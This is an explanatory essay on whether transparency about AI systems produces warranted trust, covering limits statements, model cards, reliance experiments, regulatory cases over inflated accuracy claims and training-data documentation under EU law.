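# Transparency as a route to trust in AI systems: stating purpose and limits, documenting data, reporting confidence and giving reasons

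## What transparency and trust mean, and how one might produce the other

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means making true information about a system available to people who can understand and use it. Governments and researchers ask for it from developers, the organisations that build AI systems, and from deployers, the organisations that put them to use. They ask these organisations to do four things: state what a system is for and where it fails, document its training data, report how confident the system is in an answer, and give reasons for an outcome. They usually expect this transparency to produce trust. For example, they expect a doctor who knows how a diagnostic program was tested by its makers to be readier to depend on it.

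Disclosure may make a doctor trust a program more, but the program may not deserve that trust, and a disclosure that leads more doctors to depend on a bad program has done harm. Whether openness increases trust is therefore a separate question from whether it leads people to trust the right systems and the right answers.

### Information about a system and information about an answer

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists seven meanings of "transparency", from plain-language privacy policies to the details another laboratory would need to reproduce a result. It complains that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other as a result of these differences. It sorts the research by whether the information concerns data, systems or outputs.

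For questions of trust, it is enough to distinguish information about the system as a whole from information about a single output. The system's purpose, limits and training data are the same for every user, so a developer can document them once and revise them when the system changes. Confidence and reasons apply to a single output, so the system has to provide them each time.

In credit scoring, loan officers and applicants need different kinds of transparency. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the same score exposes them to different losses. The officer may lend to someone who defaults, while the applicant may miss out on a loan she deserves or pay too much for it. The officer uses the system and has to decide how far to depend on a particular score, so she needs a confidence figure and some idea of which applicants the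 system handles badly. The applicant needs to know that a machine took part in the decision, and she needs reasons specific enough to dispute. The system's average accuracy is of little use to her.

The bank, as deployer, makes its main choice earlier, when it decides whether to buy the system, and purpose, limits and test results matter most then. An auditor wants the same material, the means to check it and a record of many outputs, since no single score can show whether the system treats two groups of applicants differently. A document written for the auditor will probably be useless to the applicant and may even do harm. Mei and colleagues warn that too much disclosure can overload readers and lower their trust.

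### The promise in policy

On 22 May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation that was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it. The recommendation aims to foster "innovation and trust in AI", according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

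Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, developers and deployers should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", to give people a general understanding of AI systems, "including their capabilities and limitations", and let them know when they are dealing with one, including at work. "Where feasible and useful", the people affected should also get a plain account of the data, factors or logic behind an output, and anyone harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it.

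The drafters go further in their published rationale, writing that public discussion and dedicated bodies can spread understanding of AI and "increase acceptance and trust". They do not add there that the systems must deserve that trust, although the recommendation as a whole concerns trustworthy AI. Their idea of transparency also generally lets developers withhold source code and proprietary datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. They accept that explanations can reduce accuracy, privacy or security.

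### Trust, and what would warrant it

Most later writers start from a definition of trust that comes from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", so there is trust only where someone has something to lose. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting party, who may be unable to monitor or control them.

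Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so nobody brings her any. Similarly, a disclosure can make an AI system easier to predict and so give people a good reason to avoid it.

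Their definition covers a party that others see as having a will of its own. That fits a developer, which has motives and makes promises, better than it fits software. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that includes research on autopilots and industrial control systems, extends the idea to machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable.

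According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three sorts of information: what it does and how reliably (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). The disclosures that people now ask of AI developers fit these categories fairly well. Test results and confidence figures relate to performance, reasons and training data relate mostly to process, and a statement of intended use relates to purpose. Lee and See add that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile, while trust based on several can be quite robust, but robust trust is desirable only if the system is good.

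A system or developer is trustworthy if it in fact deserves to have people depend on it for a given task. Jacovi and colleagues tie trustworthiness to a "contract", a specific thing the system should do, such as predict defaults correctly or avoid discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is able to fulfil it, and it may fulfil one contract but not another. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an everyday example in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures on trust in public life. She might trust her family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack.

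Either trust or trustworthiness can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user believes a system's predictions because its interface looks polished. The user may well be right, since large budgets often produce both polished interfaces and good models. But the trust is unwarranted even while the model is sound, because the user would go on believing the predictions if someone made the model worse without changing the interface. This suggests an experiment that measures people's trust before and after improving or degrading the model. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

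Documentation can influence people in the same way as the interface. Forty pages of test results may reassure a buyer who reads only the table of contents, and would reassure him just as much if the results were bad.

On this view, a successful disclosure will sometimes lower trust. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said she would aim for "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy". She mentioned the people who had trusted too much by placing their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

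### Trust and reliance

Reliance is what a person does with a system's advice, regardless of how she says she feels about it. Lee and See treat trust as one of several influences on reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because she has no time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

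O'Neill saw a similar gap between what people tell opinion polls and what they do. People say they do not trust hospital consultants, yet are cross when their operations are delayed. She thinks that when people have no alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. This also applies to any employee whose employer has told her to use an AI system.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means that users follow correct advice and override wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, write that, according to recent evidence, measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

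An AI might get 80 of 100 cases right on a task with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan. With only two options, anyone who overrides a wrong answer chooses the right one.

| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Times the user follows the AI | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Overrides selectively | 76 | 8 | 84 | 88 |
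| Overrides 16 answers at random | about 67 | about 17 | 84 | about 70 |

The selective user rejects 4 right answers but corrects 12 wrong ones, so she gets 76 + 12 = 88 cases right. She does better than both the AI alone and the user who always follows it, though she relies on it less than that user does. The random user also overrides the AI 16 times, but each override has an 80 per cent chance of spoiling a right answer and only a 20 per cent chance of correcting a wrong one. This loses 0.6 of a case per override on average, or nearly 10 cases in total, and leaves the random user about 18 cases behind the selective one. Counting only how often each user followed the AI would therefore not distinguish the best of the three from the worst.

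The selective user has some way of telling good answers from bad that average accuracy does not provide. A user who knows only that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and who has no useful judgement of her own, can do no better than follow it every time. To get from 80 to 88 per cent, she needs something that helps her judge the case in front of her, such as a confidence figure, a reason she can assess, a published limit that she recognises as applying to this applicant, or her own experience.

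Jacovi and colleagues make the point with a more extreme example, a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the model does well on one kind of case and badly on another, people can sensibly trust it on the first kind, even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for the degree to which a person trusts particular functions of a machine at particular moments, rather than the machine as a whole.

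### O'Neill's objection

In 2002, O'Neill discussed hospitals, schools and government departments, which had spent years publishing targets, league tables and audits. She argued that this had done little for trust and that the theory behind it was wrong. Transparency destroys secrecy, but in her view the main threat to trust is deception, and people can deceive others without keeping anything secret.

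Onora O'Neill argues that publication may even make people less honest, because those who know that their words will become public "may massage the truth". She mentions employers who write bland, uninformative references. Meanwhile, readers face a great deal of unsorted material, some true and some false. It doesn't help them unless somebody sorts it, and then they have to trust that person. In her view, people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. "Well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry", and more information does not make inquiry easier if nobody can question its author.

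O'Neill's argument is weakest where she remarks that trust has seemingly receded as transparency has advanced. In the same lectures, she doubts that people trust less than they used to, and thinks they have only become more used to saying that they do. She also argues that polls measure little, so she can't consistently use them as evidence against openness. Her argument about deception, sorting and checking does not depend on the polls.

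O'Neill does see value in openness. In a later essay, *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, she calls it "an effective antidote to secrecy" but argues that it asks too little of those who want to communicate. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing for business leaders, acknowledges that publication gives institutions some incentive to meet the standards expected of them. Her concern is that readers who lack time or knowledge often cannot access, follow or assess the content.

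In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen extends O'Neill's objection. O'Neill feared that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders would invent reasons. Nguyen fears that even honest experts will confine themselves to what outsiders can follow. His example is Charity Navigator, an American watchdog that for years ranked charities chiefly by the share of each donation that reached its intended recipients. This measure seems sensible to people who know little about charities. Charities responded by cutting overheads, some so far that they could no longer hire the right specialists. A developer whose customers all compare one published accuracy score has a similar incentive to raise that score at the expense of whatever it leaves out. Nguyen still thinks transparency is worth the harm it does where the stakes are high and corruption is likely.

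### What a disclosure has to do

A disclosure produces warranted trust only if it is true, reaches its reader, is understood, and changes what the reader does. *Exploiting data revolution is key to scientific and economic progress* (2012), from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, sets a similar standard for scientific evidence, which must be "accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable". *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the group behind that study, says that large-scale disclosure usually fails this test and that preparing data properly takes between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding.

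Suppose the developer of the credit-scoring system finds that it makes more mistakes on applicants under 25 and documents this. Even if the developer is honest, the statement could be false if the test set contained too few young applicants or unrepresentative ones. Jacovi and colleagues observe that trust based on test results is trust in the tests, which have to resemble the cases the system will be used on. A loan officer can't judge from the documented statement whether they do, so someone with access to the tests has to check.

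Even if the statement is true, it may never get past the bank's purchasing department, or it may reach the officer as a statistic that means nothing to her. She may also understand it but keep accepting the scores for young applicants because her manager counts the files she closes each day. For the applicant, the relevant action is an appeal, and even the clearest reasons change little for her if the bank will not hear one.

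The change also has to improve the user's decisions. An officer who learns only that the system is wrong in one case out of five may grow wary of all its answers and start overruling it on hunches. If her hunches are no better than chance, she becomes the random user in the table, and a true statement that she understood and acted on has made her decisions worse. The warning about applicants under 25 is more useful because she can recheck those files and leave the other scores alone.

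## Stating what a system is for and where it fails

Makers of AI products often describe them with a phrase such as "highly accurate, but may make mistakes". Suppose that phrase appears on the screen of a triage tool, which helps nurses in a hospital emergency department decide which patients a doctor should see at once. The phrase would be just as true of a much worse tool, so it gives nurses no particular reason to rely on this one. It also doesn't help them identify the patients the tool misjudges.

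The company could replace the phrase with a statement of the tool's purpose and limits that she can act on. The tool and its test results are fictional, but the steps would be much the same for any system with a specific task.

### From a vague claim to a usable one

The company begins by naming the task, the users and the uses it rules out. Triage nurses use the tool to sort adults who walk into the department into "urgent" and "can wait". The company excludes children, pregnant women and people who arrive by ambulance because it has no good evidence about how well the tool works for them. It has to make these choices before testing, since they determine which patients belong in the test.

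For the test, the company takes the records of 5,000 adult walk-in visits at three hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Two doctors read each full record, including what happened later, and judge that 400 of the patients were urgent. The tool marks 372 of these as urgent and misses 28. It also wrongly marks 460 of the other 4,600 as urgent.

The tool was right about 4,512 of 5,000 patients, or 90 per cent. A program that sent everybody to the waiting room would be right about 92 per cent, since 4,600 of the 5,000 could wait, but it would miss every emergency. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify calling the tool "highly accurate", and the company has to report missed emergencies and false alarms separately. It also has to give a denominator, the number of cases out of which it counts the errors. The 28 missed patients are 7 per cent of the urgent ones, but only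 1 in 149 of the 4,168 patients whom the tool marked "can wait". Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees one without its denominator can easily mistake it for the other.

The company then breaks the errors down by group, here by age.

| Age of patient | Urgent patients | Urgent patients missed | "Can wait" answers | Share of "can wait" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 320 | 12 (about 4%) | 3,692 | 1 in 308 |
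| 75 or over | 80 | 16 (20%) | 476 | 1 in 30 |
| All | 400 | 28 (7%) | 4,168 | 1 in 149 |

Patients aged 75 or over make up a fifth of the urgent cases but more than half of the misses. Only 80 urgent patients are in this group, so the tool's true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 30 per cent. The company should therefore print the counts next to the percentage.

Age is an obvious thing to check, but other weak spots are harder to guess. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) looked for them automatically by training a simpler model to predict where the original model would go wrong. The simpler model was right only 66 per cent of the time, so a developer who uses this method will probably miss some weaknesses.

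A nurse can act on a known failure only if she recognises it when it comes up. She can see that a patient is 80, but not that a patient is "unlike the training data", though engineers may explain the same errors that way. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of design guidance from Google's PAIR research group, gives an example from a running app. It advises against the message "Be careful on your evening run" and prefers a warning that it is after 6pm and that the app's routes "don't include street light data", which gives the runner something to check.

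*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) recommends that a description of a failure help the user decide whether to override the system and what to do instead. It also recommends keeping descriptions short enough to remember and limiting them to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

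The company can tell nurses to make their own assessment whenever the triage tool shows "can wait" for a patient of 75 or over. In the test, that would have meant 476 extra assessments, with a chance to catch 16 of the 28 missed patients. Double-checking every "can wait" answer would have meant 4,168 extra assessments, and the tool would then save little time. Under the narrower instruction, nobody would reassess the 12 missed urgent patients under 75, so the statement still has to include the overall figure.

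Before release, the company should show the text to nurses who didn't help write it and ask what they would do with a few sample patients. If several of them would rely on the tool to send an 80-year-old to the waiting room, the text needs more work, even if its writers think it is clear.

The company can't always fix the tool. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners described fixing one problem and seeing the model fail in some unrelated way. The right training data may also be expensive or hard to find. They add that an update can cause errors because users go on expecting the old behaviour. So the statement needs a date and a version number, and the company has to repeat the test when it changes the model.

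The result might read:

> This tool is for triage nurses sorting adults who walk into the emergency department. They should not use it for children, pregnant women or anyone who arrives by ambulance. In an October 2026 test of version 2.1 on 5,000 visits to three hospitals, the tool missed 28 of 400 urgent patients and raised 460 false alarms among the other 4,600. It missed 16 of the 80 urgent patients aged 75 or over. If it shows "can wait" for a patient of 75 or over, the nurse should assess the patient before sending them to the waiting room.

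A hospital choosing between tools needs all of this information, but a nurse at the desk mostly needs the instruction about older patients. The company could display that instruction only when an older patient comes in.

### Model cards, system cards and instructions for use

The best-known form for such a statement is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and her colleagues proposed in 2019. The card was meant to be a short document listing a model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and test results for different groups of people. According to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, its inventors then took the idea with them to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site has a standard template, but developers may leave out the sections on bias, risks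 and limitations, and many who include them write little.

A system card covers a whole product. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a playbook for managers from the University of California, Berkeley, explains that this matters because one model can power many products, each with its own instructions to the model, interface and safeguards. If the triage company builds its tool on a general-purpose model, one that can serve many tasks, the model's developer cannot know how often the finished tool misses an emergency. Only the triage company or a hospital can find that out. The developer can publish scores on standard tests, which are useful for comparing models, but it has no single task for which to report an error rate.

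The large AI laboratories build models and also run products on them, so their documents often serve as both kinds of card. Smith and Luka give Anthropic and Meta as examples. Few ordinary users read such documents, so a warning that appears only in a card will not reach most of the people it concerns. In the Berkeley group's 2026 survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers, only 32 per cent of the end users had ever looked at a model card. Google, which publishes such documents itself, paid for the playbook, but this finding does not make the industry look good.

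In the European Union (EU), some developers will have no choice about what to disclose. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires instructions for use with every high-risk system, a category that includes credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The provider, roughly the developer, must give deployers "concise, complete, correct and clear" information. This includes:

- the system's intended purpose;
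- its level of accuracy, and the measure behind that figure;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people;
- the arrangements for human oversight.

The instructions Article 13 requires come close to the triage statement, and much closer than a typical model card does, because the law ties their contents to one intended purpose. However, the provider has to give them to the hospital, which might file them where no nurse will see them, and the article does not require any written information for patients.

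These duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. Guides from earlier in the year, including Smith and Luka's, give the older timetable.

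### What developers write when they can choose

Hugging Face leaves the content of a model card to the developer, so the site is a good place to see what developers disclose voluntarily. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 model repositories there as of 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111. That is 42.8 per cent, the figure in one of the paper's captions, although the main text has 44.2 per cent. Popular models were much more likely to have a card, and repositories with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

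About 74 per cent of these cards had a section on training, but only 17.4 per cent had one on limitations and 15.4 per cent one on evaluation. Even among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, only 39 per cent had a limitations section, and about nine in ten of those sections contained disclaimers, a category that includes phrases such as "not intended for production". When developers reported test results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which would have hidden the triage tool's trouble with older patients. The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, also reports that limitations sections became rarer between 2020 and 2022. The site was growing quickly in those years, so the decline may simply reflect newcomers writing shorter cards.

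Newer counts of the whole site contradict each other. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60 per cent of models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), from a few months later, reports that 67 per cent have one, with a median length of 238 words. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the papers define a card or a model differently.

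Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found a card for 498 of them. The documentation for 376 included fields specifically about safety. They also counted words related to safety and risk, and found that a model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. The developer's identity mattered more. Meta and Google used many such words, while Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, used few. User demand therefore does not seem to be producing fuller cards.

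Counting words is a crude way to measure disclosure, though, because a developer could raise its count by adding vague sentences. Chae and colleagues themselves complain about sentences such as "may generate harmful content", which mention no test or observed failure.

Other recent studies measure different things, so they do not add up to a trend:

- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60 of 100 cards dealt with uses outside the model's scope.
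- *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.
- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 machine-readable inventories generated from Hugging Face repositories. On average, these had only 19.5 per cent of the model-card information they should have had.

The last of these covers far more than the popular models and gives the worst result by a wide margin, which fits the pattern Liang and colleagues found in 2022.

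Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card changes how much people use a model. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

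They added the cards in two batches, a week apart in November 2022. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the control group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the control group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after each batch, and the control group covered the same period. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference between the batches.

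Even a clear rise in downloads would not be evidence of warranted trust. Testing for warranted trust would have required writing honest cards for both good and bad models and checking whether users moved from the bad ones to the good ones.

### Whether a stated weakness improves decisions

Two experiments come closer to the nurse's situation, because they measured what people did with individual answers.

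Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 online workers and gave each 30 items to classify. Some judged whether hotel reviews were fake, some labelled satellite images, and some identified birds. Within each task, a third of the workers worked alone and a third saw an AI's answers. The rest saw the same kind of answers, plus a warning whenever an item belonged to one of two groups on which the AI did badly. For example, they might read that the AI was 20 per cent accurate on this type of item, or that it confused two particular classes 80 per cent of the time.

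The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control its accuracy. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right but only 3 of the 10 in the weak groups, which is 73 per cent overall. The specific warnings they gave participants were true, but they overstated the AI's overall accuracy as 90 per cent.

The warnings worked best in the bird task. For one pair of similar woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people without an AI, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw a warning did as well as those without an AI. Over the whole task, people with warnings did better than both people without an AI and the AI itself.

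In the review task, people with warnings also beat people working alone, by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points, but they did no better on the reviews that carried a warning. Their advantage came from the reviews without one, where the AI was nearly always right and they followed it.

They could have done much better. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, anyone who takes the opposite of its answer will be right 80 per cent of the time. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on every review with a warning would have got 26 of 30 right, against 22 for one who always followed it. On average, the participants did not reach even 22. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the warnings in this task gave people too little to act on. In the bird task, the warning named the two species, so a participant knew what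 to compare, whereas most people have no idea how to spot a fake review. (Those who worked alone were right 56 per cent of the time.)

On the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90 per cent of the time, and the warnings made no difference to overall accuracy. People who saw the warnings did not score significantly higher overall in any of the three tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers. The evidence for naming weaknesses therefore comes mostly from the comparison with people who had no AI and from the results for the pair of woodpeckers.

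Behzad and colleagues asked 272 people to judge from census data whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 scored judgements, with a bonus for accuracy, and learned after each one whether it was right. All but a control group had help from an AI that was right on 32 of the 40. One group saw only the AI's predictions. A second also learned at the start that the AI was 80 per cent accurate. A third saw, with each prediction, how accurate the AI was for similar individuals, which is a way of stating its strengths and weaknesses case by case. A fourth saw the AI's confidence in each answer.

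The control group, which had no AI, got 78.0 per cent right on average. People who saw only the AI's predictions got 79.0 per cent, and those who also saw the general statement about accuracy got 79.6. Neither result was significantly better than the control group's. People who saw the accuracy for similar individuals got 81.5 per cent, which was significantly better. But the researchers recruited the control group separately, so some of that difference may come from the people and not the information. Among people who had the AI, the gap between 81.5 and 79.0 per cent is small enough to be chance.

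How readily participants followed the AI is more informative. The researchers had chosen its eight wrong predictions so that the figure for similar individuals was low for four, giving participants good reason to doubt the AI, and misleadingly high for the other four. The table gives the change in the odds of following the AI, compared with people who saw only its predictions.

| Information shown | AI right | AI wrong, with a fair warning | AI wrong, with a misleadingly high figure |
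|---|---|---|---|
| "80 per cent accurate" | up 32% | up 38% (not significant) | up 31% (not significant) |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | up 123% | down 45% | up 88% |

People who had only the general figure seem to have followed the AI somewhat more often whether it was right or wrong, though the estimates for wrong answers are too uncertain to be sure. This is to be expected, since the figure is the same for every case. People who had the specific figures followed more of the right answers, and rejected more of the wrong ones when the figure gave fair warning of errors. But where the figure was too high, they followed wrong answers more often than people who had no figure. Publishing an inflated accuracy rate for some group of cases can therefore do more harm than publishing none for that group.

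The extra information did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI in either experiment, even where it changed what they did. A company that surveyed its users about trust might wrongly conclude that its warnings had no effect.

Neither experiment tested a bare disclaimer such as "may make mistakes". The closest was the statement that the AI was 80 per cent accurate, which is more informative because it gives a number. If people could not use that to tell right answers from wrong ones, they are unlikely to manage it with a vaguer statement. Google PAIR suggests that admitting a prediction could be wrong may lower trust in that prediction but lead people to rely on the product more in the long run, because they will be less disappointed by it. Sessions in both experiments lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short to test this. The participants were also ordinary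 people recruited online, so the results may not apply to a triage nurse, who has the training to make her own assessment when warned to do so.

### Claims without evidence

Readers can rarely check a published accuracy figure, so they have to trust that the company did the test. US authorities have acted against two companies whose figures they did not believe.

Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsupported. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing, but Workado's customers submitted marketing text. On this account, the company failed at the first step of the procedure,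 matching the test to the task and the users.

The FTC's press release gives the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53 per cent, and an FTC official said it "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC's analysis, however, describes the 53 per cent as accuracy on non-academic text written by AI. On an even mix of human and AI texts, a tool that caught 53 per cent of the AI texts and never flagged a human one would be right 76.5 per cent of the time, which is far better than a coin toss but still far below 98 per cent. If it flagged human texts just as often as AI texts, it would be useless.

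Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The FTC's terms bar Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. The version that the FTC published for comment would also require the company to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, so customers could see the basis for it. The FTC did not require a payment, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

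The other case concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold a generative AI product for summarising patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying it with patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious fabrications) of less than 1 per 100,000. On 18 September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. His office said in the press release that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

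As quoted in the press release, the claim does not specify what the 100,000 are. Summaries, sentences and patients would all give very different rates. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was lower than advertised, the company would also need to have checked about 300,000 items without finding a severe error. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe error in *n* items would be about *e*^(−*n*/100,000), which falls to 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 300,000. Somebody with medical knowledge would have had to compare each item with the patient's record.

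Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its error rate. Healthcare Dive reported that the company also stressed that it had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance and that the settlement was not financial. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on the products. The second promise goes further than most documentation, because publishing information does not ensure that staff understand it.

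The immediate consequences for both companies were mostly embarrassment and paperwork. A cautious competitor might still decide it is safest to publish no figures and go back to "may make mistakes", since regulators will find it harder to prove a vague sentence false. Makers of high-risk systems in the EU will lose that option once Article 13 applies, because they will have to state a level of accuracy and how they measured it.

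## Documenting the training data and methods

An accuracy figure covers only the kinds of cases in the test. The training data can give a buyer some idea of how an AI system will do on other cases, because systems tend to be less reliable on cases that were rare in training. It may also explain a weakness found in testing.

Suppose the makers of the fictional triage tool started with records of 100,000 past visits, 20,000 of them by patients aged 75 or over. They then deleted every record without a blood pressure reading. Nurses at these hospitals often took frail patients straight to a bed and wrote the reading on a separate form, so the deletion removed 40 per cent of the older patients' records and only 10 per cent of the others. That left 12,000 older patients among 84,000 visits, and their share fell from 20 to 14 per cent. The patients whose records were deleted were probably also sicker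 than most. A buyer who is told about this rule, and not just that the company used 84,000 visits, has a plausible explanation for why the tool misses so many urgent older patients, and she can ask the company to restore the records and retrain the tool.

### What a usable record contains

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first circulated in 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet that electronics manufacturers supply with a component. Dataset creators would answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses would suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. Gebru and her co-authors wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. The paper also advised against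 automating the answers, in the hope that writing them would make people think.

A datasheet describes one dataset, but the developer of a large language model combines and alters many, so its record has to cover the mixture too. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set out a demanding list of what companies should disclose about that mixture in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For example, they expect a company to name its five largest sources for each way it acquires data. The table below draws partly on their list.

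| Item | What the record should state | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of datasets and websites, and how much came from each | Look for her own work, or for gaps |
| Collection dates | Start and end dates, and the version of any public dataset | Judge whether the data are out of date |
| Licences | The terms for each source, and any payment | Check whether the developer had permission |
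| Personal data | What kinds, and how the people concerned were told | Object, or ask for deletion |
| Filtering | Each rule, its purpose and how much it removed | Spot groups that the rule thinned out |
| Synthetic data | Which model generated it, and what for | Look for errors copied from that model |
| Human labelling | The instructions, and who the labellers were and what they earned | Judge what the labels really mean |
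| Later training stages | The data and the goal at each stage | Trace where a behaviour may have come from |

Labelling is easy to overlook. If the triage company labelled patients "urgent" only when a doctor admitted them within a day, a patient whom the hospital wrongly sent home was labelled as someone who could wait. The tool would learn to repeat that mistake, and the mistake would be scored as correct in any test that used the same labels. A buyer can discover this only from the labelling instructions.

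The later stages of training matter most for general-purpose models. A developer usually begins by training the model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. It then trains the model further on example answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks where a program rewards successful attempts. The data from these later stages may be a tiny part of the total, but they strongly influence how the model responds to users. Documentation that covers only the web pages used in the first stage omits these data.

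Some of this information is more useful in a form that software can read. Croissant, a format that the engineering consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts a dataset's name, creator, licence, files and structure into standard fields. An optional extension covers matters such as labelling and personal data. Hugging Face generates Croissant files automatically for many of the datasets on its site. An engineer can search thousands of datasets for those whose licences permit commercial use, which would take weeks by hand. However, the software copies whatever licence the uploader entered and can't supply the reasons that Gebru and her co-authors wanted people to think about.

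### What European and Californian law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's AI Office issued a template for it on 24 July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe it as a six-page form in three sections ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI):

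- **General information.** The developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the broad types of data, such as text or images.
- **List of data sources.** Separate parts cover public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from the web, users' data, synthetic data and anything else.
- **Data processing.** The developer explains how it respected limits on text and data mining, such as copyright owners' refusals, and how it removed illegal content.

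Larger developers must list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. The duty to publish summaries began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish them for models released before the duty began.

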